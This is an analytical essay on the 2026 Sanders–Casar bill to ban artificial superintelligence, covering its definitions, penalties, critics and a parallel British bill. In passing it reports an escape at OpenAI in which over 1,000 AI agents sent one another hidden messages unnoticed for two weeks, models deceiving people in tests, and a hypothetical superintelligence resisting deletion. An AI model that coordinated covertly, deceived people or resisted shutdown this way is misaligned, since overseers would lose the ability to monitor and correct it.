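Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. They released its text on September 23, in the week of the speeches at the United Nations. In May, Sanders had asked for progress towards a treaty in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. By September he also wanted a domestic law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

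The sponsors justified the bill in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, by citing that summer's escape at OpenAI. More than 1,000 AI agents had sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages (one read "We should obey collective"), and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted the companies' promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders and Casar say the bill would hold the companies to these commitments.

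This is only partly right, because each company had reserved the right to judge its own safeguards. The bill would give that power to the government, and much of the argument since September has been about how broadly officials could use it.

### What counts as superintelligence

Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the text defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is illegal. The summary that Sanders and Casar had published on September 3 was wider. Both differ from the definitions in the Statement and in MIRI's draft treaty:

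| Text | Test of ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Statement, October 2025 | Outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | None | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| Sponsors' summary, September 3, 2026 | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government |
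| The bill, September 23, 2026 | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The final wording is better than the summary's. On September 3, the day the sponsors announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The summary's "match or exceed" test could have permanently banned Astra.

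But the bill's test still doesn't specify which humans an AI has to outperform. A chatbot that knows more law, medicine and mathematics than the average adult might already qualify. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, as the Statement's "all humans" implies, the chatbot would have to improve much more. Ball had predicted in his debate with Tegmark that any statute would have this kind of problem.

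The bill also reaches systems that are not superintelligent by anyone's definition. Del Schlangen, who quotes the text in an article for Reason, explains that it lists six "precursor" traits, which it describes broadly as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. From Schlangen's article and from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the ability to:

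- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- give people "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

In their press release the sponsors had also singled out systems that can subvert commands to shut down.

### The pause and the new department

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI temporarily. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, as in the earlier arithmetic for that draft, a developer would need to run about 800 of them for a year to reach the limit. The 16 chips that MIRI would let anyone keep would take about fifty years. Only well-funded organisations could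 break this rule, so officials could enforce it without counting the chips people keep at home.

The ban on precursor traits is harder to confine to big companies because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation went into it. It also covers possession, and anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine. On the wording Schlangen quotes, a programmer who keeps a copy of a model that can break into computers might therefore be committing an offence.

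A new Cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, would enforce these rules with advice from a board of experts. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public. The department would monitor the leading systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. This roughly combines Tegmark's licensing regime with a permanent ban.

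The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, but American agencies can stay short of staff for a long time. The Federal Election Commission lacked enough commissioners to do its main work for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, because the president and the Senate had not filled the empty seats. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, and one close to the industry could quickly fill them with people who would approve everything.

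Presidents can also dismiss Cabinet secretaries whenever they like. A commission with members from both parties would have been somewhat harder to turn against a particular company, although since 2025 the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss some commissioners too. Still, voters choose the president and Congress, and a later Congress could repeal the law by ordinary legislation, whereas Thiel's world state and MIRI's two-member Council have no comparable checks.

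### Prison, dissolution and destruction

In their summary, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or circumvent the pause or the bans. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them. Earlier proposed American and European AI rules relied mostly on fines. For instance, a 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

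The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The terms are similar in length, since federal law provides up to 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but that offence requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully or knowingly. Schlangen points out that the AI bill would also punish recklessness.

Dissolving a company is a blunt punishment because it falls on every employee and customer, most of whom had no part in the offence. It is also difficult to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. But a fine might not deter a company that expects superintelligence to make it richer than any company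 in history.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Officials could do this fairly easily if the only copy were in one company's data centre and the system did not resist. If the developer had released the model for download, officials would have to find everyone who had saved a copy. A superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would prevent officials from deleting it, so the power would be useful only against less dangerous systems.

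### Schlangen's case against the bill

Schlangen's article appeared on November 19 in the same libertarian magazine that had published Chilson's review of the book. Unlike Chilson, who had attacked a treaty that nobody had drafted in full, Schlangen could quote a bill. His main objections are that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, that its sponsors' own words imply it covers models already in use, and that its criminal penalties reach reckless conduct.

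Governments ban many things because of the harm they could do. Possessing anthrax without authorisation is a crime even if nobody catches it, and few libertarians would want the law to wait for an outbreak. The complaint is much stronger against the phrase "could lead to". Anthrax is itself dangerous, whereas a precursor trait in a model might help to bring about a different and more dangerous system later. Almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence in that sense.

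American courts are wary of criminal laws this vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because people could not tell in advance which crimes it covered. Sanders and Casar's bill is more definite because it lists six traits, and it would be more definite still if they dropped the general phrase and banned only what is on the list.

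Schlangen bases the point about existing models on the sponsors' September 23 press release, in which they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Schlangen grants that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

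The same is true of other traits. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. By then, researchers had also caught several companies' models deceiving people in tests. If a court read the list literally, it would probably be illegal for the companies to possess any of the leading models on the market.

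The rest of the bill suggests that the sponsors don't want this. They would pause the development of advanced AI and then grant charters to companies that build or sell it, but there would be nothing to charter if every advanced system were illegal. The department would also be responsible for removing dangerous abilities, which implies that officials would let companies repair some models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A judge might therefore read the traits narrowly, but people facing 20 years in prison shouldn't have to rely on that.

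The penalties for recklessness are the most serious of the three problems when combined with the others. In American law, people are usually reckless if they disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk they know about. Every competent researcher knows that a model's abilities are hard to predict, so one who starts a large training run knows that the model may be able to deceive people or write malicious code. A prosecutor would only need to persuade a jury that the risk was unjustifiable.

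Limiting the crime to intentional violations would defeat much of its purpose. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that whoever builds a fatal superintelligence will do so by mistake. The sponsors could instead keep prison terms for people who recklessly risk building a superintelligence, use fines for precursor traits, and protect anyone who followed a plan the department had approved. These changes would make the bill less frightening to ordinary engineers without weakening the central ban.

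### Other objections, and the sponsors' answers

Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He worries about losing benefits such as faster medical research and lower costs for families. This criticism applies more to the pause and the precursor traits than to the ban on superintelligence, since companies have already found many of these benefits in much weaker systems.

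According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the bill. Steinhauser had himself called earlier that month for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the AI race.

Others, including people in the technology industry, told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary mentions export controls as another means, but the American pause would take effect without waiting for either. Casar answered that companies in other industries don't get to set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but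 it does not address the objection that Chinese companies would soon catch up.

President Trump did not want an agreement and had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more limited agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Some of the bill's supporters work for companies that it could dissolve. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Cerón Uribe thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objects to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, thinks the present course will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for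 humanity".

These endorsements are evidence about the charge of harsh policing because they show that some of the people most exposed to the penalties want the law. They don't show how most of the two men's colleagues feel. Both statements concern the danger of superintelligence and the value of a ban, but neither man defended the penalty for recklessness or the list of traits, which are the parts most likely to bring an engineer to court.

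### The British bill

Members of the British Parliament had their own bill by September 8, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described both countries' efforts. The campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti founded, supports the British bill and told the law firm Pinsent Masons that it was working with legislators elsewhere on similar bills.

A speaker in favour of the British bill presented it as a matter of national security. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", and said it could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. He said "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union.

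The slogan reverses Thiel's argument. Thiel expects fear of AI to make countries surrender their independence to a world state, while the speaker wanted a national parliament to ban superintelligence to keep the country independent. A British law would need no foreign inspectors, and the next Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority.

A British ban would protect Britain rather poorly by itself. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the law would affect a leading developer, but Google could move the work to California. A superintelligence built there could attack British power stations over the internet just as easily as one built in London. A national ban is therefore much more open to the objection that it would not work than to the charge of unchecked global power.

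The bill's chances depend mainly on the British government, which controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons. Few bills become law without its support.

### A narrower bill on AI that improves itself

The American bill, now numbered S. 5493, has not become law and is unlikely to. Republicans control the current Congress, and the Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass when the sponsors released it. If both chambers have not passed it by the time the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

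Casar has already begun to talk about a narrower bill. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X, meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. He said companies could not let self-improvement go unchecked "until we have better control on the situation".

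The word "until" makes this prohibition conditional, like the Statement's and unlike the permanent ban in Casar's first bill. The proposal also shares the Statement's weakness, because Casar did not say who would judge whether people had better control. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and, as Schlangen notes, never defines it.

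A definition would be difficult but probably not impossible. AI already helps to write the software that companies use to train the next AI, so a ban on any such help would stop ordinary programming. Congress could instead adapt METR's method by limiting how much AI may speed up a company's research and having outside evaluators measure the speedup. The measurement would be uncertain, and evaluators would need access to confidential records at a handful of companies. But the government would have no reason to search homes or track every chip, and researchers outside those companies could carry on as before. Of all the proposals in 2026, this is probably the one Ball's Supreme Court justices could most easily turn into a single question.

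### How much of the 2025 demands the American bill would meet

Sanders and Casar's ban has no conditions, so in that respect it is stricter than the Statement's, which would lapse once two conditions were met. Someone like Bengio, who seems to expect a ban to end, might think it goes too far. But it is far weaker than the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, since it would bind only people under American law until other governments signed agreements. The sponsors' lists of provisions contain no limit on how many chips a person may own, no ban on publishing research and no threat of bombing.

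The bill most closely matches the four steps that Aguirre requested on behalf of FLI that same week. It would do something like three of them: licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. But Aguirre would hold executives criminally liable when their systems cause significant harm, while the bill would punish people before any harm had happened, which bears on Schlangen's first complaint.

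It is less clear that the Statement's broad coalition will unite behind a law. Steve Bannon, one of its best-known conservative signatories, attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. But his attendance does not show that he would support a new federal department that a progressive senator designed, and both of the bill's sponsors are on the American left. Ball had said that nobody would feel good about signing a detailed version of the Statement. The employees who endorsed this bill show that he overstated the point, but his prediction may still hold for Bannon.

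### Concentrated power without a ban

Ball joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead its Strategic Futures team, which will advise senior leaders on policy for the most advanced AI. He therefore has a stake in any argument about a law that could dissolve the company, although he held much the same views before he took the job and says he will keep writing independently. Shortly before he started, he warned in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president.

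His evidence came from things the US government had already done:

- The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and Ball said he would have resigned over it if he had still worked at the White House.
- Officials imposed worldwide export controls on the most advanced models with about 90 minutes' notice.
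- Users lost access to Anthropic's new Fable model soon after its release, following government intervention. Ball said the official explanation kept shifting.
- An executive order on cybersecurity set up a voluntary programme in which intelligence agencies, mainly the National Security Agency, test models for 30 days before release.

The testing programme especially worried Ball because its details are secret. Agencies could be testing models the public doesn't know exist, against standards nobody is allowed to disclose. He thinks a society learns to live with a new technology through millions of people trying it, and that a small group of officials who know little about AI will make worse decisions.

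None of this needed a ban on superintelligence. The 2025 bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was meant to test advanced AI systems rather than prohibit them, yet it would also have the government study options for extreme cases, including nationalising AI. A government that expects AI to decide who wins the next war has a strong motive to take control of it, with or without a ban on superintelligence, and Trump's remark about winning superintelligence suggests that his government does expect this.

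Ball's 2026 evidence therefore weakens his 2025 argument that a ban would lead governments to monopolise the technology. If governments are moving towards a monopoly anyway, a ban can fairly be blamed only if it makes matters worse. It might even help, since a department that has to publish its rules and defend them in court would be more open than a secret programme at an intelligence agency.

The same evidence is also a good reason to distrust the new department. Officials who could label an American company a supply chain risk during a dispute could do far more to a company that needed their charter to exist. They could threaten to revoke the charter if the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance, and would seldom have to carry out the threat. Ball hopes that AI companies can resist such pressure because the government depends on them and because so many banks,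 universities and businesses use their products. The power to dissolve the companies would give the government more leverage over them.

However, one of Ball's observations supports the bill by Sanders and Casar. He expects companies to make their most important decisions, including those about recursive self-improvement, while a model is still used only internally. A law that applied only at release would come too late. The bill covers internal use, which is intrusive but addresses the problem Ball describes.

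Because their ban is permanent, it also gives nobody a reason to set up the approved laboratory that Ball feared in 2025. But the ban could create a monopoly in another way if it doesn't explicitly bind the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. American courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so under a rule that "no person" may develop superintelligence, those agencies could become the only American institutions free to build it.
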